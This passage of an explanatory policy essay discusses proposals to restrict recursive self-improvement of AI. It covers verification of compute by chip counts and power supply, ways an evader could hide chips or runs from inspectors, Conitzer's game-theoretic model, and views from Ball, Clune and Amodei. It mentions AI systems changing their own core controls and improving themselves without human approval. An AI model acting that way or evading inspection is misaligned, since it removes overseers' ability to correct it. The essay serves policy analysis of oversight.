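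The waiting period is easier to check, but only a change to the weights restarts the clock. Even a small round of fine-tuning would count, while an agent rewriting its own scaffold or memory wouldn't. Parekh reports that Anthropic has already adopted a voluntary wait of 14 days and is asking for 60 to 90 days in law. If training a new model takes 60 days and each generation helps to build the next, a 14-day wait allows about five generations a year and a 90-day wait fewer than two and a half.

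The main proposals compare as follows.

| Proposal | What it would restrict | Who would check | What they would see | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Systems able to copy or improve themselves without human approval and help | Not named in the sentence | Not specified there | Scientists' statement from 2024 |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Models that recursively self-improve or change their own core controls | Auditors inside laboratories, reporting to a new agency | The laboratory's work from the inside | Planned, late September 2026 |
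| SAFE AI Act | Growth in capabilities or inputs, and weak human oversight | Government evaluators inside companies | Models before internal or external use | Discussion draft, early December 2026 |
| SB 27 (California) | Share of computing used for research, and early use of new models in research | Independent verifiers and a state office | Monthly safety reports | Introduced 7 December 2026 |

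None of these is law. Even if SB 27 passed, it would have little hold over a laboratory in China.

### What could a rival's inspectors see?

A government can send evaluators into companies on its own territory, but it needs a rival's permission to send them abroad. The Clearer Thinking episode raises the measures usually proposed for an agreement between the United States and China: tracking chips, setting thresholds for training runs and inspecting sites. These measures are much more effective for monitoring machines than for monitoring ideas.

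| What inspectors want to know | Evidence they could use | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips a country has | Factory output, shipping records, counts on site | Smuggled or unrecorded chips |
| Where large clusters are | Power supply, cooling equipment, satellite images | What the chips are calculating |
| Whether a declared training run is genuine | Records of the run, with samples repeated on other machines | Runs that nobody declared |
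| Whether small experiments are going on | Little that sets them apart from other computing | Nearly all of them |
| Whether someone has found a better training method | Interviews, publications, whistleblowers | Nearly everything |

Power supply is useful for verification because a state can't easily disguise it. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, a cluster of 100,000 chips needs 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. A cluster that size is large enough for a frontier training run. A cluster of 1,000 chips needs only 1.4 megawatts, which many ordinary industrial sites use. The smaller cluster could complete 10²⁴ operations in about a month, which is far too few for today's largest models but plenty for testing ideas.

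A chip count would have to be very accurate to be enough by itself. If records covered 99 per cent of the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, the missing 1 per cent would equal 160,000 H100s, which could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 18 days. But those chips would also need more than 200 megawatts, so an evader would have to deceive inspectors who monitor power use as well as those who count chips. Spreading the chips over many small sites would hide the power demand but create heavy traffic between the sites.

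Inspectors enforcing a ban on recursive self-improvement would have the most trouble determining whether a person or an AI is doing the research. A chip runs an experiment the same way no matter who thought of it, so inspectors couldn't find out by counting chips. An agreement that rivals could verify would in practice limit large-scale AI training in general, including training that people direct.

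Closer checks are possible, but inspectors who see enough to confirm what a training run is for may also learn how to copy it. A sealed device in the rival's data centre could partly solve this by reporting only whether the run matches its declaration. The rival would then reasonably worry that the device might be sending other information, since Simmons found a hidden channel in a disarmament scheme. The defence is again to allow only a few fixed messages at fixed times.

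### Would a promise hold?

Even perfect inspection can only show that a rival has kept its promise so far. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a related promise, that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other countries, and gives two reasons rivals might not believe it. First, power may shift, so a penalty that would deter a state today may not deter it once AI has made it far richer and stronger. Second, intentions may change, either because new leaders take over or because the current ones are tempted by an advantage that nobody has had before.

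Both problems apply to a ban on RSI. States usually punish broken promises in later dealings, which deters little if the cheater expects to dominate those dealings. Patell and Guest think promises become more feasible when rivals are unsure how much AI could shift the balance of power, because they then need less reassurance. They also consider actions that would make the feared behaviour very difficult or impossible. The equivalent for RSI would be a limit on the number of chips in one place, which takes longer to reverse than a policy.

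### Conitzer's game

Conitzer uses game theory to ask when two rivals would want to start RSI. Each can start it or hold back. Starting brings a player a benefit of 1, and each RSI process does expected damage *r* to both players. A player's payoff is 1 − *r* when only that player starts, −*r* when only the rival does, and 0 when neither does. When both start, each player's payoff is 1 − 2*r* if the risks add up, or 1 − *r* if they don't add up at all because RSI either always ends in disaster or never does.

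| Payoff to one player | Risks add up, *r* = 1/4 | Risks add up, *r* = 3/4 | Risks add up, *r* = 3/2 | Risks don't add up, *r* = 3/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both start | 1/2 | −1/2 | −2 | −1/2 |
| Only this player starts | 3/4 | 1/4 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Only the rival starts | −1/4 | −3/4 | −3/2 | −3/2 |
| Neither starts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a low risk of 1/4, each player does better by starting, whatever the rival does, and both end up better off than if neither had started, so there is no reason for a ban. With a risk of 3/4, each still does better by starting, but both end up at −1/2 instead of the 0 they would have had if neither had started, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. When the risks add up and *r* is 3/2, even a selfish player does better by not starting, so neither needs a treaty to hold back.

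The last column is a game of trust, which game theorists call a *stag hunt*. Each player does best by doing what the rival does. If the rival starts, the danger is there anyway, so the player may as well have the benefit. Conitzer compares this to two tenants who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. One candle would be enough to burn it down, so a tenant gains nothing by going without if the other lights candles. Conitzer finds it odd that both would end up lighting them, since not lighting candles is the natural starting point. One explanation is that they got into the habit when they could safely light tiny candles, and now only large ones are available.

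Conitzer expects the truth to lie somewhere between the two assumptions about risk. Suppose a second RSI process adds half as much damage as the first. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma when *r* is between 2/3 and 1, and a game of trust when *r* is between 1 and 2. When *r* is above 2, neither player wants to start an RSI process.

In the prisoner's dilemma in the table, a player gains 1/4 by cheating even if certain that the rival is honest, so trust alone can't sustain a ban. To deter cheating, the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty has to exceed 1/4. If inspectors would catch half of all violations, the penalty must exceed 1/2, which is half the benefit of RSI. Inspectors would also have to catch the cheater early enough to impose the penalty, since power may shift in the cheater's favor.

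In a game of trust, each side will hold back without the threat of a penalty if it is confident enough that its rival will too. In the last column, starting gives −1/2 whatever the rival does, while holding back gives −3/2 multiplied by the chance that the rival starts, so holding back is better if that chance is below one in three. If *r* were 10, holding back would be better if the chance were below nine in ten. Inspections that would miss far too many violations to work in a prisoner's dilemma could therefore be good enough for two rivals who both believe that RSI is very dangerous.

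But the two sides have to agree about that. Suppose the risks aren't additive, and one side puts *r* at 1/4 while the other puts it at 3/2. The optimist will start whatever the other side does, and the pessimist, knowing this, also does better by starting. Evidence about the danger could help as much as better inspection, but Conitzer doubts that anyone understands the risks of RSI well enough to put a number on them.

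### What to do while verification is weak

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, wants limits before a treaty is ready. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) repeats a call by the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, for countries to press companies to limit their use of recursive self-improvement immediately, until research has made it safe. Meanwhile, governments would invest in hardware verification for a later deal that includes China and the United States. A country can press its own companies without inspecting a rival, but how much it gives up by doing so depends on what the rival does in the meantime.

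Mowshowitz now supports SB 27 because he thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. A year earlier, he would not have endorsed a bill like it because he worried more about badly written rules and feared the state would apply them poorly or too aggressively. The short timeline is a reason to accept a cruder rule, but that reason weakens if his forecast is wrong.

In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, AI researcher Jeff Clune gives three reasons for going ahead carefully. He argues that superintelligence could cure diseases and relieve poverty on a scale that outweighs the dangers. He thinks self-improving AI is inevitable, so people who care about safety should be among those who build it. He also argues that the same methods can make AI safer, for instance by automatically searching a model for surprising abilities and failures, as he and his colleagues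 have done.

The third reason is the most concrete, and a ban that ignored it would also stop some useful safety research. The second is weaker as an argument against a ban. It may justify one person's choice of career, since one person can't stop the field, but states acting together might be able to. In a game of trust, going ahead is rational because you believe others will. Clune also co-founded a company, Recursive Superintelligence, to build self-improving AI, though he has supported work on AI risk for years.

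In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in early 2026, Dean Ball accepts that automated AI research could lead to superintelligence within months or a couple of years. But he doubts that officials could design good safety standards for it yet, and thinks a bad attempt would probably make laboratories' practices worse. More advanced AI will also change which standards are possible and which are desirable.

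Ball proposes that independent private bodies, under federal supervision, check whether laboratories keep their published promises. His model is the financial audit, which he estimates costs public companies less than 0.1 per cent of revenue on average. To show why such bodies are needed, he cites a dispute from early 2026, when a campaign group accused OpenAI, within a day of a release, of breaking a new California law that requires developers to follow their own safety plans. The plans were ambiguous, and no trusted institution existed to settle the dispute. Ball admits that verifiers could be captured by the industry, impose costs that keep new companies out, or treat the checks as a formality. He also discloses ties to organisations that work on verification and AI insurance.

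Ball's doubt is strongest against detailed technical standards and weaker against a waiting period, which officials can require without knowing how to make AI safe. Parts of his alternative have since entered the debate in Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that two of the bills competing with the SAFE AI Act would rely on independent verification organisations. But a verifier that only checks whether a company keeps its promises can't block self-improvement if the company never promised to avoid it.

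Others fear that a ban nobody can verify would be worse than none, because it would stop the companies and countries that obey it, give the lead to those that don't, and push the research to places where evaluators can't see it. Ginns and colleagues prefer supervised automation partly because they see no prospect of an international agreement. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI. In Conitzer's terms, careful development might reduce *r* from 3/4 to 1/4 and turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game that both sides win. Amodei runs Anthropic, which could continue its work under this approach, but he is also asking for a legal limit on his own company's speed.

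This argument works only if both sides are careful, since recklessness by either side harms both. A rival's promise to develop AI carefully is harder to check than a promise to stop large training runs, because inspectors would have to judge how the rival uses its chips as well as how many it is running.
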